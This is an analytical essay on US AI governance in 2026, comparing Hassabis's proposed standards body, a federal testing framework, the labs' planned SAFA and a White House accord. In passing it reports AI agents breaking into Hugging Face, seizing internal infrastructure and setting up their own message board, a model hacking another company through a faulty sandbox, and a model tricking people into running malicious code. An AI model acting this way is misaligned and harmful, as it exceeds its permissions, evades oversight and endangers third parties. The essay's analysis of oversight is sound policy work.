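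Axios reported that the framework applies to models "with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but defines neither term clearly. The developer of a strong programming model therefore cannot tell whether the government expects to see it. Hassabis's benchmarks would have made it clearer which models were covered, once the Standards Body had chosen them.

The government reviews the models itself under the framework. Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body to run the tests, with help from federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security. His version would have more money for engineers, but the government's has the advantage that no lab pays the people who judge its model.

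It is less clear which dangers the government's testers look for. "National security risks" could include biological weapons, which the June order's hacking tests did not cover. But Transformer reports that the White House had only just asked senior health and cyber officials to investigate whether AI could create new biological dangers, so any testing for them was probably at an early stage. Representative Celeste Maloy introduced a separate bill, the ATOMIC Act, which would have the Department of Energy evaluate advanced AI systems for nuclear dangers. Hassabis had proposed that one organisation coordinate all of this work.

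The two designs differ most over open-weight models. The framework exempts them, while Hassabis would test any that scored high enough. News of the exemption came out on 4 August, and the next day the Daily Signal reported that the administration was thinking of including them after all. Officials had also considered sanctions against Chinese developers of open models but backed off when Silicon Valley objected. By the end of the month, according to *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026), they were considering a ban on Chinese open models, over protests from the chipmaker Nvidia and other companies. A test like the one Hassabis proposed would have given the administration an option between exempting Chinese open models and banning them, because those that passed could have stayed on the market.

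The framework reportedly encourages companies to wait until a model is "as close to public release as possible" before sharing it with the government, and once they have shared it, their own employees have to stop using it. John Schulman, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, pointed out that this could make the labs less safe. If a lab gives the government a new version of a model for a month, its engineers will go on using an earlier version with weaker safeguards to write code and run experiments. The lab can shorten the interruption by sharing the model at the last moment, but then the testers have less time.

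Hassabis's plan has no such freeze. Neither scheme would require a lab to show a model to anyone before using it internally, and some of the summer's most alarming incidents happened during internal use. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. At a security conference in early August, OpenAI disclosed that several weeks before that attack, agents had taken over some of the company's internal infrastructure and created a message board to talk to each other. OpenAI had continued training and evaluating the models anyway.

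Both sceptics of AI regulation and advocates of stronger safeguards objected to the framework's secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a sceptic, accepted that the government might have good reason to classify its benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger safeguards, argued that rules can restrain companies only if outsiders know what they are. Chilson's distinction also applies to the Standards Body. Hassabis wanted some test questions kept secret so that labs could not train for them, but publishing the rules on which models are covered and who gets access to those models would not help labs do that.

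The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed freedom of information requests for the framework, and a group of Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner demanded to see it. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment expected secrecy to remain the default as long as the White House held the power to regulate AI. Moving that power to an industry body would not necessarily end the secrecy, because the Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies, not private organisations. Congress could require such a body to publish its rules, or the body's founders could choose to do so.

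Congress was working on other bills. Representative Jay Obernolte wanted a House committee to vote in September on the FRONTIER Act, which he sponsored with Lori Trahan. In the Senate, an AI framework stalled in the Commerce Committee after Senator Maria Cantwell and Anthropic both disagreed with it, and Cantwell then called for national security agencies to assess the most powerful systems. Transformer describes none of these as a bill for a self-regulatory organisation. In late September, 李 wrote in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that Congress was still moving slowly because of the manoeuvring before November's midterm elections.

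### The draft executive order

The Treasury's July draft would have created an independent regulator answerable to the SEC. *美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, 杨's Chinese account of Bloomberg's original report, adds that the industry would have funded the regulator, but also lists funding among the undecided points.

In August the administration circulated a draft executive order for a self-regulatory organisation whose members would be the companies with state-of-the-art models. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* describes the order, citing two people who had seen a draft. The order probably grew out of the Treasury draft, since both had the same basic design. Hess describes the planned organisation as a public-private body that would supervise the release of AI models, which is close to what Hassabis had asked for.

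If Thomas is right that compulsory membership needs a statute, then by signing the order Trump would have created only the voluntary stage of Hassabis's plan. The order could still have given the new body official standing and a federal supervisor from the start.

By 28 August the order had stalled, having failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. 李 blames public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Both explanations could be true, because Zuckerberg had access to Trump and reportedly telephoned him about the proposed regulator (Constantin, 2026, *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*). David Sacks made his "Trojan horse" attack on a FINRA for AI on 21 August, when the draft was probably already circulating. Zuckerberg and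 Sacks had also lobbied against the June order, but had only delayed and softened it.

Senior administration officials had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), a reprint of a mid-September Wall Street Journal report. They evidently could not agree on any. Constantin reports that by 4 September both models under consideration involved a regulator run by the industry, and adds that every binding review Washington had proposed had become voluntary.

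The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to 李. This effectively shelved the draft without formally rejecting it, and departed from Hassabis's plan for a federally overseen body.

### Hassabis and the September calls for a slowdown

Public alarm about AI grew in early September. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Bilal Chughtai, formerly of Google DeepMind, wrote that AI could kill everyone and that people might be running out of time to prevent it. On 12 September Amodei called for slower AI development. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported the idea, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times.

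Hassabis's support is consistent with his essay, which included a coordinated slowdown, and with his answer about a pause in Davos in January. In AFP's account, he supplied none of the details missing from the essay, and AFP gives no indication that he had revised his plan for a Standards Body.

Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as "hoaxes". Huang called them irresponsible at a conference in Los Angeles on 14 September, and Trump telephoned him while he was on stage. The labs had little reason to expect Trump to organise a slowdown, or to protect them from antitrust suits if they organised one themselves.

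Two of the labs separately said they would slow down. According to Stan, Altman told the UN Security Council on 23 September that OpenAI would do so. At about the same time 华尔街见闻, the Chinese site that published 李's article, reported in a headline that Amodei had said Anthropic would slow its AI research for safety reasons.

These statements do not amount to a coordinated slowdown, because the reports mention no common start date, measure or method of checking. If OpenAI postponed its next big training run and Anthropic released fewer models, each could truthfully say it had slowed down, but neither would know how much the other had given up. Google's part is even harder to judge, because Hassabis backed Amodei's call but no longer controls Gemini's development.

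### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI announced that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, and that the idea had originated in Hassabis's proposal. This is the most direct evidence that his essay had an effect. In July the other labs had praised it without promising anything.

Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reported that they had first considered partnering with the government and turned to self-regulation when that stalled. They tentatively named the organisation the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

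SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, much as Hassabis had suggested. It would also turn labs' existing safety promises into specific practices. For example, a lab that has promised to protect its models from theft might have to meet a particular security standard.

SAFA also plans two tasks in response to the summer's accidents. One is to write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents, a subject Hassabis's essay does not mention. Such rules could partly make up for his neglect of unreleased models, because a lab would have to report an accident even if the model involved was never released. But the report would come after the harm, which a test might have prevented.

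SAFA would also set qualifications for outside auditors, whose mistakes can affect several labs at once. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 hacked into another company, reportedly because an outside evaluator called Irregular had set up the sandbox incorrectly. Transformer reports that Irregular had also worked with Anthropic, which had disclosed the same fault a week earlier.

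The companies' working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI was already doing some of this testing for the government, but 李 reports that some members of the group doubted CAISI had the resources for the increasingly complex tests frontier models need. They wanted to supplement CAISI's tests. Nobody had settled how the two organisations would divide the work or avoid duplicating it. CAISI was in a poor position to negotiate because it had lost two directors since the spring, the second being Chris Fall in July.

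As in Hassabis's plan, the organisation would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. The founders did not expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round, although the standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. This would delay tests of many of the open models Hassabis had warned about in July.

| | Hassabis's plan, July | Federal framework, August | SAFA, as planned in September |
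|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | The Standards Body, with federal agencies and outside auditors | The federal government | Outside testers, and possibly SAFA itself |
| Models covered | All above the benchmark thresholds, open or closed | Closed models with advanced abilities and national security risks | Models above SAFA's benchmarks, with many open developers left out at first |
| Federal role | Supervises the body | Runs the review | None |
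| What the public can see | The plan, with no promise to publish results | Neither the rules nor the classified tests | Undecided |
| Obligation to take part | Voluntary at first, then a required pass for US sales | Voluntary | Enforcement powers not yet defined |

The labs based SAFA on FINRA, but a lab that left SAFA could go on selling its models, so SAFA would lack the power that makes brokers obey FINRA. No agency would approve SAFA's rules, which would make it closer to a trade association than to a self-regulatory organisation in the usual American sense. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already founded a trade association, the Frontier Model Forum, which also works on safety standards. 李 reports that SAFA is meant to enforce standards better than the Forum and be more directly involved in testing.

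Because SAFA would be independent of the government, it could change a test within days, without waiting for an agency to collect public comments. The constitutional limits on private regulators that worried Thomas would matter less, because SAFA would exercise no government power. But antitrust law would be a greater danger, because the labs would have no federal sponsor to vouch for their reasons. They could probably share accident reports fairly safely, but an agreement to slow down together would be much riskier.

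### Candidates to run it

By late September the working group was discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. 金融界 reported that the three companies had approached Sriram Krishnan about the top job. Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm a16z, had been a senior White House adviser on AI from January 2025 to June 2026, so he would have known the officials who had just failed to agree on a regulator.

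Other names 李 gives for the leadership posts include Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden, former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, and David Friedberg, an investor and co-host of All-In, the podcast on which Sacks had attacked the idea. The group had not formally approached everyone on its list, so some may never have agreed to be considered.

These candidates were closer to the politically skilled people Thomas wanted than to the Turing Award winners Hassabis had in mind for the board. The technical expertise would come from the scientific adviser. Candidates for that role included Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advised CAISI and sat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano could have helped SAFA and CAISI work together, but his seat at the foundation would have made it hard to present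 him as independent of OpenAI.

In August Anthropic also hired Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had helped write the 2023 proposal for an international panel on AI safety. He became the company's first chief global affairs officer, with the job of improving its relations with the Trump administration.

Critics doubted that the industry could police itself, whoever was in charge. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, made a similar criticism at a conference in Amsterdam, according to Stan. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to respond to public concern without solving the problem. SAFA could answer this criticism by publishing an unfavourable finding about one of its founders' models, but it is unclear from the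 reports whether it would have the right to do so.

### The White House accord of 29 September

Five days after the news about SAFA, Trump signed a different agreement with the industry, the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, at a White House lunch. It calls for labs to have four layers of safety controls but sets no penalties or timetable, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

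The idea came out of a conversation Zuckerberg had the week before at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. Gold (2026) first reported this in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, and Politico confirmed it with five people familiar with the meeting. Zuckerberg was sitting next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Huang and sent a draft to other executives before the lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests, and two of Politico's sources said he and administration officials also helped shape the text.

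The two men whose opposition had helped stop the draft executive order produced the agreement that Trump signed. It required far less of them than Hassabis's compulsory test would have. A company could sign the accord and do nothing for a year without missing a deadline or facing a penalty. Zuckerberg told reporters that "this is a start" and that the industry might do more later.

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Nadella had praised Hassabis's essay in July, so he may have thought the accord too weak, but he could equally have had an unrelated objection.

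The accord and SAFA are compatible. SAFA could, for example, write detailed standards for the controls called for in the accord. But the president could now point to the accord whenever someone demanded a regulator, which probably weakened the case for reviving the executive order.

### Reactions outside the United States

On 22 September, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI. At the Security Council the next day, Altman asked for national and international standards. OpenAI had also urged Washington to lead a worldwide effort on standards for AI systems that improve themselves. Stan treats these events as background to the labs' plan and presents none of them as a reply to Hassabis.

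They are relevant, however, to his hope that an American body would become the starting point for shared international standards. The 21 governments wanted a say in overseeing the most advanced systems. As the labs planned it, SAFA would not answer even to the American government, so foreign governments would have less reason to trust it than a body under federal supervision.

The sharpest foreign criticism of the American labs came from Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with them. On 13 September he published a blog post about who gets to write the rules for AI and whose interests they protect. The Straits Times reports that he had accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and cites this as a sign that there was no consensus on how to proceed. Gomez has a commercial interest, but the plans for SAFA gave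 him some grounds for complaint, because three large companies were designing the organisation and discussing who should run it before they had decided who else could join. Hassabis had at least reserved places for open-source representatives on the board of his proposed watchdog.

Britain did not have to take an American certificate on trust, because its government's AI Security Institute could already test American models. In a trial that Transformer described in early August, the institute gave Mythos 5 access to the internet, and the model tried to trick real people into approving and running malicious code in real open-source software. The institute urged caution in interpreting the incident.

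China had different worries about American AI. Before Xi's visit, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was increasingly concerned about the use of Mythos as an offensive weapon. That gave China a reason to want limits on American models, but little reason to trust a group run by the companies that build them.

### October to December

The detailed reports on SAFA date from September. From then until 6 December, there seems to have been no news that it had opened, appointed a chief executive or tested a model. The labs may still have been pursuing it, since their timetable ran into early 2027.

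Hassabis had told Axios in July that setting up the Standards Body should take months. He thought 18 months might remain before open models became too dangerous for any government to control, and by 6 December nearly five of those months had passed.
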